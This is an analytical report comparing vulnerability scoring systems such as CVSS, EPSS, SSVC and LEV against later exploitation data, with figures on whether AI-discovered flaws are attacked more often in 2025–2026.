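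The design probably makes CVSS look weaker than it was. For this table, the researchers matched the samples on how much damage each flaw could do, and potential damage is a large part of the score. It is a little like testing whether height helps basketball players after choosing a comparison group of the same height. The unmatched figures in the preprint are somewhat kinder:

| Rule, on all 49,599 flaws | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency | Compared with chance |
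|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 6 or higher | 56% | 79% | 3.6% | 1.4 times better |
| Score of 9 or higher | 14% | 48% | 8.7% | 3.4 times better |

A high threshold was therefore informative, but it missed half of the attacked flaws, and more than nine in ten of the flaws it selected had no known attack. These numbers are old and use version 2 of CVSS. They also cover only attacks widespread enough for Symantec's products to catch, which leaves out most targeted break-ins.

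The preprint also suggests why the score did so badly. One part of the score is meant to reflect how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, but almost every flaw, attacked or not, scored between 8 and 10 on that part, so it barely helped to separate one flaw from another. Evidence of what attackers were doing worked much better. Symantec had seen attacks on 76 of the 93 flaws that scored 6 or higher and appeared in the ready-made attack kits criminals sold at the time.

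### Comparing rival systems

Other scoring systems might make up for what CVSS misses. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS with SSVC, EPSS and the Exploitability Index on their 600 Microsoft flaws, which dated from April to July 2024. The Exploitability Index is a neural network that scores a flaw using its description and how often attackers have exploited the same product. (Microsoft has a different rating with the same name.) The researchers assigned the SSVC values themselves, three times, for organisations where the affected system mattered a little, somewhat or a lot.

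Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It was between −0.01 and 0.01 when CVSS was compared with each of the other systems.

The kappa figures exaggerate the disagreement. The researchers calculated them by dividing most of the scales into ten equal bands, which puts an EPSS probability of 0.35 in the same band as a CVSS score of 3.5, even though 0.35 is unusually high for EPSS and 3.5 is low for CVSS. Comparing the order in which two systems rank the flaws avoids this problem, and by that measure CVSS had a weak to moderate correlation with both EPSS and the Exploitability Index.

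Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in CISA KEV, and CVSS rated twelve of them 7.0 or higher. But more than half of all 600 were also in CVSS's top three bands, which makes that result less impressive. CVSS also gives many flaws the same score, so a list of its top 20 flaws grew to 198 once the tied ones were included.

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the kind of network that attackers broke into in 2015 to cut off electricity in part of Ukraine. It compares the scores given to 592 CVEs in software such a network might run by CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner, a private system owned by the defence company Lockheed Martin.

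Of the flaws, 113 had scores from both version 2 and version 3 of CVSS. The two versions ranked these flaws in a similar order, with correlations of 0.86 for the exploitability part of the score and 0.82 for the impact part. But the average score rose from 6.4 in version 2 to 7.6 in version 3, and the typical gap for a single flaw was 1.5 points. An organisation that kept a rule such as "patch everything above 7" when it switched versions would have found many more flaws above the threshold, although the flaws had not changed.

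EPSS and IronMiner agreed fairly closely with each other (0.77) and only moderately with CVSS, as one would expect, since EPSS and IronMiner both try to estimate exploitation. The paper is not a neutral test of IronMiner, because IronMiner was trained on which flaws are listed in CISA KEV and some of the paper's authors work for Lockheed Martin. SSVC put 621 of the study's 659 records into its lowest category, Track.

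Hellsten and colleagues wanted to go beyond earlier comparisons by showing how the choice of scoring system affects a particular network's defence. Their results show how differently the systems score that network's flaws, but not whether any of the resulting patch orders would have stopped the attackers.

### The objection to the formula

CVSS scorers choose between ordered labels. A flaw with "High" attack complexity is harder to exploit than one with "Low", but the labels don't measure how much harder. The version 3 formula nonetheless gives Low a weight of 0.77 and High a weight of 0.44. In 2018, Jonathan Spring and four co-authors at the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to these weights, arguing that the formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified", according to Wunder and colleagues.

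Flaw A lets anyone on the internet take over a machine, but only under difficult conditions. Flaw B is easy to exploit, but the attacker must already have an ordinary account on the machine. Both have high impacts and an unchanged scope, and the formula scores A at 8.1 and B at 7.8. If the weight for High complexity were 0.35 instead of 0.44, High would still be harder than Low, but A would score 7.7 and rank below B. The order of the two flaws therefore depends on a number that can't be derived from the labels, even when the scorers' judgements stay the same.

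CVSS's designers used a list of 100 real vulnerabilities in developing the formula, so its weights are not arbitrary, and there is some reason to trust its scores for familiar kinds of flaw. There is much less reason to treat the difference between 6.9 and 7.0 as meaningful, or to average scores across a company's machines as if a 10 were exactly twice as bad as a 5.

Spring and his co-authors also objected that companies use the Base score directly as a measure of risk. FIRST's own documents warn against this. They describe the Base score as a measure of severity and advise people to consider other factors, such as financial loss or danger to life.

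This is a fair answer to Allodi and Massacci, who tested the score for a purpose FIRST never claimed it served, but not to the findings on consistency or the objection about arithmetic, which apply equally to a measure of severity. It also doesn't match how people use the score. In Wunder's survey, 59% used CVSS to prioritise vulnerabilities and 56% used it to assess risk, but only 55% used at least one of the optional scores that adjust for threats and local conditions.

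Whether CVSS measures severity is also largely untested. A proper test would check whether successful attacks on flaws rated 9.8 do more damage than those on flaws rated 7.5. Koscinski and colleagues point out that nobody has comprehensive data on the harm exploited flaws have caused, so researchers keep testing CVSS against data on attacks instead.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023, and several of its changes address the problems that Wunder's raters had. It replaces Scope with separate ratings for the effects on the vulnerable system and on other systems. User Interaction now has three values instead of two, so scorers can distinguish a victim who merely opens a page from one who does something deliberate. Part of Attack Complexity has become a separate metric for conditions that must exist on the target. These changes bring the number of Base metrics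 to eleven.

FIRST also dropped the weighted formula and instead sorted the possible combinations of metrics into 270 groups, had experts compare the groups, and based the scores on the resulting order. This partly answers the CERT objection, because the ranking now rests on people's judgement of whole flaws instead of on multiplying weights for separate labels. But scores still run from 0 to 10 with one decimal place and the same bands, so two scorers who disagree can still end up on opposite sides of 7.0.

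New labels also make it harder to mistake a Base score for a full assessment. CVSS-B marks a score that uses only Base metrics, while CVSS-BTE marks one that also accounts for threats and the local environment.

Some evidence suggests that people can use the new metrics consistently. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, eight people rated possible attacks using the eleven Base metrics and ten further factors specific to AI. The severity bands calculated from their answers matched those from an earlier rater in 111 of 120 cases. The participants had practised on two examples, and the questionnaire described the set-up of the system under attack, so they had more help than someone scoring an ordinary CVE. Each band was also based on 21 answers, so one disagreement matters less than it does in version 3.1.

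Some ambiguities remain. Zhang and colleagues report that after the release, FIRST's CVSS group spent several meetings clarifying the User Interaction metric and then revised its user guide.

Most public scoring still uses the older versions. In September 2026, nearly three years after version 4 was released, Hellsten and colleagues still described it as emerging and 3.1 as the most widely accepted. GitHub's December 2025 score for the n8n flaw used version 3.1. Old versions of CVSS tend to stay in use. More than a year after 3.1 came out, 38% of Wunder's participants still used 3.0 in their daily work and 13% used version 2, which dates from 2007. During the transition, a queue sorted by score can mix two versions, and a 7.2 in one needn't mean the same as a 7.2 in the other.

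## Exploit forecasts checked against later attacks

FIRST warns against treating a severity score as a measure of risk, and it publishes EPSS, a separate forecast of which flaws attackers will use. Volunteers at FIRST have developed EPSS since 2020. Empirical Security, a company that one of the EPSS authors co-founded, now builds and maintains the model. EPSS gives defenders a head start only if a flaw scores high before attackers use it.

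### From attack sightings to a daily score

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of how EPSS works, based on version 3 of the model. Training starts with a record of past attacks. Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise run intrusion detectors and honeypots around the world, most of which raise an alert when traffic matches the known signature of an attack on a particular CVE. The EPSS team merges the alerts into a single yes or no for each CVE on each day. Failed attempts count as a yes, as do attempts on machines that don't have the flaw. From July 2016 to the end of 2022, the sensors detected attacks on 12,243 of the 192,035 published CVEs, or 6.4%.

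The team then describes every CVE with 1,477 inputs:

| Input | Number | Source in version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the affected product | 1,096 | NVD |
| Type of weakness | 188 | NVD |
| Terms in the description | 147 | CVE list |
| References, counted by type | 17 | CVE list, NVD |
| CVSS metrics | 15 | NVD |
| Presence in scanners and security-testing tools | 4 | Four such tools |
| Public attack code | 3 | Exploit-DB, GitHub, Metasploit |
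| Presence on lists of notable flaws | 3 | CISA KEV, Google Project Zero, Zero Day Initiative |
| Mentions on Twitter | 3 | Twitter |
| Days since publication | 1 | CVE list |

The model is a series of decision trees. Each tree splits the CVEs by one input after another, such as whether the attack toolkit Metasploit has a module for the flaw, and gives each CVE a number. Training adds one tree at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' error. A CVE's numbers add up to the probability that a sensor will record an attack on it in the next 30 days. The three inputs on public attack code affected the scores more than any other group among the 1,477 inputs. The most influential single input was the number of references in the CVE record.

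A probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that attackers go on to use about 10% of the flaws scored 0.10. Jacobs and colleagues trained the model on data up to October 2022, scored every CVE as of 1 December, and compared the scores with attacks over the next 30 days. The forecasts closely matched the outcomes, with a Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) of 0.0162. Almost 8,000 flaws came under attack that month, about 4% of the total, so giving every flaw a score of 0.04 would have produced a Brier score of about 0.04.

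Calibrated scores can be combined. If a server has 50 flaws with a score of 0.01 each, and attacks on them are independent, the chance that attackers will use at least one of them somewhere within 30 days is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. This is not the chance of an attack on that server.

The team collects the inputs again every day, rescores every published CVE and releases the results for free. A score can therefore jump overnight when somebody posts attack code. Version 1 could not do this because it was a spreadsheet formula with 16 inputs fixed at publication, and it forecast exploitation over the whole first year. Version 2 introduced a tree-based model, daily updates and a 30-day window, which is closer to companies' patching cycles.

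### What the makers measured

The next table compares EPSS with simpler rules. The version 4 figures come from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, and the rest from Jacobs and colleagues.

| Test | Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3, December 2022 | CVSS of 9.1 or higher | 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| | EPSS, at the same effort | 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| | Listed in CISA KEV | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
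| | Has a Metasploit module | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
| Version 4, early 2025 | CVSS of 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| | EPSS, at the same coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

On these figures, EPSS lets an organisation cover the same share of attacked flaws with about an eighth of the work. The comparison favours EPSS in one respect, because it includes every CVE ever published. By early 2025 the sensors recorded attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month, while CNAs published fewer than 4,000 new ones. At least two-thirds of the attacked flaws had therefore been public for over a month, and many probably had attack code and a long record of attacks, which made them easier to predict than newly published CVEs.

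Version 4, released in March 2025, added data on malware activity, attacks that antivirus and similar software detects on individual computers, and web mentions from hundreds of sources. These additions changed how many flaws a given threshold selects. Empirical Security's *EPSS* compares the counts for versions 3 and 4 at each threshold, and the two curves cross at a score of about 0.025. A company that kept its old threshold therefore got a queue of a different length for the same flaws, unless that threshold was near 0.025.

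Version 5 of EPSS followed on 15 June 2026, with better calibration and a better classifier for attack code. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scored 0.633 on data from 4 May, against 0.514 for version 4. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.0. The measure appears to be the one used in the version 3 paper, the area under a curve that plots efficiency against coverage. If so, random guessing scores the base rate, which means sensors saw attacks on roughly 2.5% of CVEs.

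Version 3 scored 0.779 on the same kind of measure in 2022, when the base rate was higher and the record of attacks was different. Only scores from the same day's data are comparable, so the 2022 score doesn't show that version 3 was better than its successors. Empirical Security compared versions 4 and 5 on the same data, but it chose the date, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the company holds the attack records.

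### An independent test

Outsiders can test the published scores because FIRST archives them. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) used the archive to examine which vulnerabilities a defender with a fixed budget would have picked with the information available at the time.

The study covered CVEs published between 17 March 2025, when EPSS version 4 scores began, and 31 December 2025, and a second group published from January to March 2026. For each CVE, the researchers reconstructed the EPSS and CVSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They removed rejected records and flaws already in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, ranked the rest separately by each score, and selected the top 5% of each list. A selection counted as a success if CISA added the flaw to the catalog within the following 180 days.

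| | Published March to December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Selected by each rule | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later added to CISA KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, in the EPSS selection | 16 | 3 |
| In the CVSS selection | 5 | 4 |
| In both | 2 | 2 |
| In neither | 21 | 6 |

For 2025, EPSS covered 40% of the 40 flaws that joined CISA's catalog, and CVSS covered 12.5%. A random 5% of flaws would have included about two of the 40, so EPSS did eight times better than chance. Only 0.83% of the flaws EPSS selected joined the catalog, far below the 47% efficiency its makers report, mainly because the two tests count different things. The makers count any attack a sensor detects on a flaw of any age. CISA lists only a few flaws, and Martinuz and Ceravolo left out those it had already listed.

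The early 2026 sample of 11 flaws is too small to support a conclusion. Two were only in the CVSS selection and one was only in the EPSS selection. In 2025, 14 flaws were only in the EPSS selection and 3 were only in the CVSS selection. If the two rules were equally good and the flaws independent, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about once in 80 tries. Both results are for EPSS version 4, since the last scoring day was 30 April 2026, six weeks before version 5 came out.

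The 30-day wait leaves out the most urgent cases. In the 2025 group, CISA listed 92 flaws within 30 days of publication and 40 later. Martinuz and Ceravolo repeated the test with scores from day 7, when 60 flaws were still to be listed. EPSS selected 23 of them and CVSS selected 14. Even a ranking made on day 7 would have come too late to warn of the 70 flaws CISA had already listed.

The n8n flaw was in the 2025 group. On day 7, 26 December, its EPSS score was only 0.035, but that was still in the top 5%, and GitHub's CVSS score of 9.9 put it on the CVSS list too. By day 30 its EPSS score was 0.638. The researchers used NIST's CVSS score when there was one, and NIST's 8.8 was too low for the CVSS list. EPSS therefore ranked the flaw near the top about 11 weeks before CISA listed it. But the first report of signs of attacks is also from 26 December, so the high ranking may not have come before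 the attacks.

### Thousands of flaws tied at 9.8

CVSS has only 101 possible scores, and many flaws get 9.8, the score for any flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a machine without an account or a victim's help. In the 2025 group, 241 CVEs scored higher than 9.8, which left 1,678 places for the 3,743 CVEs that scored exactly 9.8. The researchers broke the tie by taking the earliest published first, a rule they had fixed in advance.

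A different rule could have produced a different result. Three of the 40 later-listed flaws scored above 9.8 and six scored exactly 9.8. With the best possible luck in the tie, the CVSS list would have included all nine, and with the worst luck only the first three. The general formulas are:

lowest = a + max(0, r − (T − q))

highest = a + min(r, q)

Here a is the number of flaws above the tie that CISA later listed, T is the number of tied flaws, q is the number of tied flaws that CISA later listed, and r is the number of places left. For 2025, the lowest possible count is 3 + max(0, 1,678 − 3,737) = 3, and the highest is 3 + 6 = 9. EPSS had 16, which is more than any way of breaking the tie could give. Choosing at random among the tied flaws would give an average of 5.7.

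For early 2026, CVSS could have selected anywhere from one to five of the flaws that CISA later listed, depending on how ties at the cutoff were broken. EPSS selected three. The tie-breaking rule took older flaws first and stopped at those published on 11 February. This included three of the four tied flaws that CISA later listed but not the fourth, published on 11 March, which gave CVSS a total of four. Breaking ties at random would have given it 2.6 on average, so its narrow win came from publication dates. EPSS scores have many more decimal places, and no more than 19 flaws ever tied at its cutoff.

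The CVSS result also depended on who assigned the scores. NIST supplied only 24% of the scores in the 2025 group and 35% in the 2026 group, and other providers such as CNAs and CISA supplied the rest. With only NIST's scores, the CVSS selection included one of the 40 later-listed flaws in the 2025 group and none of the 11 in the 2026 group. This reflects how little NIST had scored by day 30, when it had rated only six of the 40.

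### Low scores just before a listing

Parla (2024), in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, checked the EPSS scores that flaws had before CISA listed them as exploited. Between March 2023 and July 2024, CISA added 250 flaws to its catalog, and more than two-thirds of them had an EPSS score below 0.36 just beforehand. Jacobs and colleagues had calculated that a threshold of 0.36 best balanced coverage and efficiency for EPSS version 3. Among the 90 flaws with a CVSS score of 9.0 or more, 57 had CVE numbers from 2023 or later, and 42 of those had consistently low EPSS scores, mostly under 0.10, before CISA listed them.

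All but two of the older flaws had high scores before they were listed, but those scores may not be predictions either. A flaw in the data-processing program Apache Flink scored about 0.90 for over a year before its listing in May 2024, but researchers had already reported extensive attacks on it in the winter of 2020 to 2021. Parla concluded that EPSS is mostly a trailing indicator of attacks.

Several later studies agree. Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the flaws in CISA KEV had an EPSS score above 0.5 before listing, and that 22.4% had no score before their known exploitation. Barracuda's *The KEV gap* (2026) found that EPSS rose before the listing for about a fifth of flaws. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* studied 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA added to KEV between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that the median change in score was 121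 times larger after the listing than before it. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated attack testing, reports that Gordeychik followed EPSS scores over time and confirmed Parla's pattern.

Part of the jump in a flaw's score after a CISA KEV listing may be automatic, because version 3 used these listings as an input and later versions may have kept that input.

These studies start from flaws that attackers used, so they can measure coverage but not efficiency. A system that gave every flaw a score of 0.90 would pass Parla's test perfectly but be useless for triage. An attack on a low-scored flaw also doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong. If 40,000 flaws each have a score of 0.005 and the forecasts are right, attackers will use about 200 of them.

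The n8n flaw scored 0.035, which put it in the top 5%. An organisation that worked down the list as far as its staff could manage would have reached it, but one that acted only on scores of at least 0.36, Parla's threshold, would not have.

Defenders of EPSS also point out that it and CISA KEV draw on different evidence. CISA's staff choose entries by hand, while the EPSS model learns only from what the sensors detect. Cyentia's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* reports that low-scoring flaws in the catalog are more likely to need access to the machine itself. This explains the mismatch, but it doesn't help a company attacked through one of those flaws.

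The estimates of coverage are similar despite the different methods. About a third of Parla's 250 flaws had reached the threshold before CISA listed them, and Martinuz and Ceravolo's 5% selection included 40% in 2025. EPSS identifies a useful minority of the flaws that CISA goes on to list, but misses most of them. JupiterOne's *EPSS Exploration Of Exploits* quotes EPSS's creator, Jay Jacobs, who fairly argues that one should compare it with real alternatives, not with perfection. In 2025 the alternative was CVSS, which did much worse.

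### What the sensors miss

CERT/CC (2022), the Carnegie Mellon group whose researchers had criticised the CVSS formula, raised other objections to version 2. Only a handful of people could see the code and data, and the companies that donated the data could stop at any time. CERT/CC also argued that "exploited in the wild" was misleading, because in practice it meant that a detection signature had fired on the network of an AlienVault or Fortinet customer. Only about 10% of CVEs had such a signature, so the sensors could not have recorded attacks on the rest.

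The developers have addressed some of these criticisms. Version 3 used four data partners, and version 4 added detections on individual computers. The archive of daily scores allows tests such as Martinuz and Ceravolo's, which need no access to the model. The attack records are still private, so outsiders cannot check the calibration. Empirical Security also sells a more detailed model, which gives it a reason to present the free one favorably and to keep some data private.

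Sensor bias matters most for organisations that differ from the sensor companies' customers. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their sensors sit mainly at the edges of office networks and are poorly placed to detect attacks on medical devices, vehicles or industrial equipment. Hellsten and colleagues report very low EPSS scores for equipment such as that in power substations, which they explain by saying criminals would struggle to make money from such attacks. Missing sensors would produce the same low scores. A power company can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right, and state-backed attackers don't need to make money, so a low score shouldn't reassure it.

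EPSS can give low scores to exploited flaws even in ordinary office products. Parla found that CVE-2024-21762, a serious flaw in Fortinet's firewalls, kept a score near zero throughout the six months after publication, even though CISA had listed it as exploited and Fortinet supplies data to EPSS.

The model also depends on information that NIST now supplies for fewer flaws. In version 3, about 88% of the inputs came from NVD data on vendors, weakness types and CVSS metrics. Version 4 uses data from CNAs and CISA as a backup. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, EPSS had a score for every eligible flaw, including six later-listed ones with no usable CVSS score. But scores may be less accurate when inputs are missing, and Empirical Security's announcements of versions 4 and 5 don't report results for flaws that NIST has not enriched.

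Some of the model's inputs can change when the danger doesn't. Parla reports that the score for Log4Shell, a famous flaw in a widely used Java component, fell by more than 30 points under version 2 when Metasploit's module for it disappeared, and recovered when the module came back about 25 days later. Attackers could take advantage of this by planting false signals or choosing flaws with low scores, though Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence that they had. The model also counts attack code without running it, according to *FORGE*, so convincing but broken code could raise a score.

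### Estimating whether a flaw has already been attacked

EPSS forecasts future attacks, and its documentation advises people to ignore it once they have evidence that attackers are using a flaw. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), published by NIST, proposes a measure called LEV, which uses old EPSS scores to estimate whether attackers have already used a flaw.

The calculation divides the time since a flaw's first EPSS score into 30-day windows and takes the score from the first day of each one. If the score is p, the chance of no attack in that window is 1 − p. Multiplying these gives the chance of no attack in any window, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one:

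LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ × d/30)

The last window may be incomplete, so the formula scales its score in proportion to the number of days d that have passed. For a flaw with scores of 0.10 and 0.20 in two full windows and 0.10 in a window that is half over, LEV is 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.32.

Low EPSS scores over many windows can add up to a high LEV. Mell and Spring give the example of CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in the WordPress plugin SupportCandy. Its EPSS score never exceeded 0.16 in the 20 windows, but its LEV was 0.70. They suggest ranking flaws by the highest of three numbers: the EPSS score, the LEV, and 1.0 for any flaw on a list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

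The LEV formula would be right if each month's attacks were independent, but attackers often use the same flaws month after month. Suppose 1,000 flaws all have a score of 0.05, and attackers use the same 50 every month. The scores are correct, since 5% of the flaws are attacked each month. After 20 months, the formula gives each flaw a 64% chance of having been attacked, but only 5% have been. Mell and Spring argue that LEV is a minimum because a past attack makes another more likely. But by the same reasoning, a flaw that has gone months without an attack is less likely to be attacked, which makes LEV too high.

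One check suggests that LEV does overestimate exploitation. Applied to all CVEs in January 2025, it implied that attackers had exploited at least 39,925 of them (14.6%). A year later, Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* reported just over 17,700 exploited CVEs in the company's own records. Some of the excess comes from the less accurate early versions of EPSS. For CVEs published since version 3 began, LEV implied that attackers had exploited only 1,006 of 66,125 (1.5%).

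Mell and Spring say they don't know the size of the error and need private attack data to measure it. They also describe a variant, LEV2, which divides each day's score by 30 to get a daily probability and combines these probabilities over days. Risk Based Prioritization objects in its *Introduction to LEV* that this shortcut fails for high scores. A flaw that scores 0.90 every day for 30 days should come out at 0.90, but LEV2 gives 1 − 0.97³⁰, or 0.60.

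### Counting stars on GitHub

*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) presents a predictor built from public data alone. People often post attack code on GitHub, where other users can "star" a project to bookmark it or "fork" it to make their own copy. The GitHub Popularity Metric of a CVE is the number of different users who created, starred or forked a project about it.

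A GitHub project popularity of 12 or more worked best as a sign of exploitation. Of the 2,012 flaws that reached it, 873 (43%) were on the researchers' combined lists of exploited flaws. They report a score of about 0.51, which balances this efficiency against coverage, but they measure coverage only among exploited flaws that had a GitHub project. Only about 2.5% of all CVEs have one. The rule covered 19% of the 4,610 flaws on the combined lists.

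The researchers call the metric predictive because interest peaks before CISA lists a flaw. In the 412 cases they compared over 30-day periods, the busiest period averaged 176 interactions before listing and 14 afterwards. They included only flaws with some activity shortly before the listing, which favours this result. Attacks usually precede a listing, so interest that precedes it may still follow the first attacks.

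The metric has nonetheless identified flaws that the official systems overlooked. CVE-2024-21683 had a popularity of 166 while the CVE list still marked it as rejected. Days later, leaked chats from the Black Basta ransomware gang mentioned the flaw, and its status changed to published. EPSS scores only published CVEs, so it could not have flagged the flaw before then.

EPSS version 5 includes a modified version of the metric that counts total stars, forks and watches instead of distinct users, so one person who stars ten projects counts ten times. This makes the count easier to inflate with fake accounts, a risk the researchers also acknowledge for their own version.

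### Anthropic's advice and its critics

In April 2026, alongside its work on AI-accelerated attacks, Anthropic advised defenders to patch everything in CISA KEV first, then everything above an EPSS threshold they choose. This would "turn thousands of open CVEs into a manageable queue", according to CSO Online's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (2026). Anthropic also advised them to plan for ten times as many findings.

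Checking for known attacks before using EPSS makes sense, because known attacks are better evidence than a forecast. Choosing the EPSS threshold is harder, and Anthropic left it open. Cisco Talos (2026) counted about 3,700 CVEs with a CVSS score of 9.0 or more in the first half of 2026. Only 32 of them had an EPSS score of at least 0.5, and CISA had already listed 25 of those in its KEV catalog. A company that set its threshold at 0.5 would therefore have added seven critical flaws to its KEV queue in six months. A lower threshold gives more warning but adds more work, and the right level changes with each new version of the EPSS model. It is simpler to decide how many flaws the staff can handle and take that many from the top of the EPSS ranking.

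Some people recommend combining EPSS with CVSS, and Martinuz and Ceravolo's figures allow a rough test of this. In the 2025 group, the 5% of flaws selected by EPSS and the 5% selected by CVSS together held 3,570 flaws, or 9.3% of the total, and included 19 of the 40 that were later listed. Selecting 10% by EPSS alone included 20, so adding CVSS didn't help. In early 2026, the combination included five of the 11 later listed, while selecting 10% by EPSS alone included only three. CVSS also measures how much damage an attack would do, and EPSS doesn't, so a company may have other reasons to use both.

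Ramy Houssaini of Cloudflare told CSO Online that EPSS relies on "lagging, 30-day historical data" when AI has cut the time to attack to minutes. The 30 days are the period that EPSS forecasts, not the age of its data, which the team updates daily. But he is partly right, because a daily score can't warn anyone about an attack that begins within hours. Public attack code, the model's strongest group of inputs, is also appearing sooner. According to Akhoundali and colleagues, the median delay between a CVE's publication and the first attack code on GitHub fell from six days in 2024 to one day in 2025. Houssaini recommends real-time protection instead, which Cloudflare sells.

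Aaron Weismann of Main Line Health, a hospital group, doubted that hospitals and utilities could act on the advice, because they run old equipment that they can't patch quickly. A better ranking doesn't solve that problem. A global forecast also doesn't account for which machines an organisation runs or whether attackers can reach them, as Empirical Security itself acknowledges.

EPSS cannot score flaws that have no CVE number, although James Robinson of the security company Netskope told CSO Online that it would be extremely useful for the ones that AI models find. Most of the entries in Anthropic's disclosure ledger still had no published CVE in late July, so Anthropic's advice did not yet apply to them.

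## Whether attackers are using the extra vulnerabilities

In the first half of 2026, attackers started using only slightly more vulnerabilities than in the previous six months, although CNAs published far more. The evidence comes from VulnCheck, which compared two dates for each flaw in its KEV catalog: the date of the earliest evidence of an attack and the date the CVE became public.

The catalog gained 495 flaws from January to June, 10% more than in the previous half-year, while the number of published CVEs rose by 45%. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

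That ratio is not the share of new CVEs that attackers used, because many of the 495 were old. VulnCheck reports that 148 had been public for more than a year, including 55 that had been public for more than four years. Grouping CVEs by publication date gives a better test. About 200 of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 31 days, close to the figures for 2025 (194) and 2024 (196). The share of new CVEs attacked that quickly fell from roughly 0.8% to 0.6% in a year, based on Epoch AI's counts of new CVEs.

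Figures from Rapid7, another security company, show a similar pattern. According to its *New Report* (2026), CNAs published 8,539 High and Critical CVEs from April to June, twice as many as a year earlier, but the number of newly exploited flaws stayed at about 40.

One likely reason is that attackers already had more flaws than they could profitably use. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes a study by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, of vulnerabilities from 2023. Of the flaws with public attack code, 72% had no known attacks. A flaw in a WordPress payments plugin was simple to exploit, and attackers used it soon after somebody published code. A flaw in Fortinet's firewalls also had public code and immediate publicity, but attackers took much longer to use it because they had to get past several layers of protection on each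 device.

### Flaws credited to AI

To find out whether attackers favour flaws that AI discovered, VulnCheck combined the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative's list of AI-assisted discoveries with its own record of CVEs credited to Anthropic. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities on the combined list, or 1.3%. The 14 included flaws in Windows, the Linux kernel, BeyondTrust's remote-access software and the messaging program ActiveMQ. Only one of the 14 was among the 126 CVEs from Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

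VulnCheck concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be attacked than others, since 1.3% is close to the overall 1.4%. But the 1.4% counts attacks on flaws of any age, while the 1.3% is the share of a particular set of flaws that attackers have used. A fairer comparison for the 1.3% is the share of all CVEs published in the first half of 2026 that attackers had used by the end of June. That share is at most 1.0%, since no more than 347 of the 495 attacked flaws can have been that new, and at least about 0.6%, based on the 200 attacked within a month.

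AI-credited flaws may therefore have been somewhat more likely to come under attack. But with only 14 cases, a long-run rate anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2% would fit the data. Crediting AI is also voluntary, and people may be more likely to do so when they announce an important flaw.

There is good reason to expect a higher rate. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that half of the flaws Google considered likely AI discoveries allowed remote code execution (running commands on someone else's machine), compared with 26% of other CVEs. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws as low risk, against 69% of the rest. Google attributes much of this difference to people pointing the tools at important software instead of scanning everything.

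### Google's faster growth

Google's analysts see attacks rising much faster than VulnCheck does. Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Greig reports that attackers used 141 of the flaws disclosed from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about 67%.

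| | Period | Newly exploited flaws | Change | Change in published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January to June 2026 | 495 | +10% on the previous half-year | +45% |
| Rapid7 | April to June 2026 | 40 | roughly steady | High and Critical CVEs doubled |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | January to August 2026 | 141 | monthly average up 67% on 2025 | monthly average up 79%, from Epoch AI's counts |

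Google's data suggest that the number of exploited vulnerabilities grew almost as fast as the number published. Dividing Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities by Epoch AI's count of published ones gives 0.27% for 2025 and 0.25% for the first eight months of 2026. Google's own figure for 2026 is 0.23%, or one in 431, according to Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* ("AI is changing the search for vulnerabilities").

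The counts disagree partly because only Google's includes July and August. Google's 141 flaws were all disclosed during the period, while VulnCheck includes older flaws first seen exploited during it. Google also seems to require stronger evidence. VulnCheck lists 28 newly exploited flaws in AI products, including n8n, but Google confirmed attacks on only a handful of the more than 1,500 AI-product flaws disclosed in 2026.

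The two studies agree more closely on which kind of attack is growing. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists, and an n-day is one they first use after the patch exists. According to Mascellino, Google's average for zero-days rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, with 22 in August. Subtracting zero-days from the totals leaves about three n-days a month in 2025 and six to seven in 2026.

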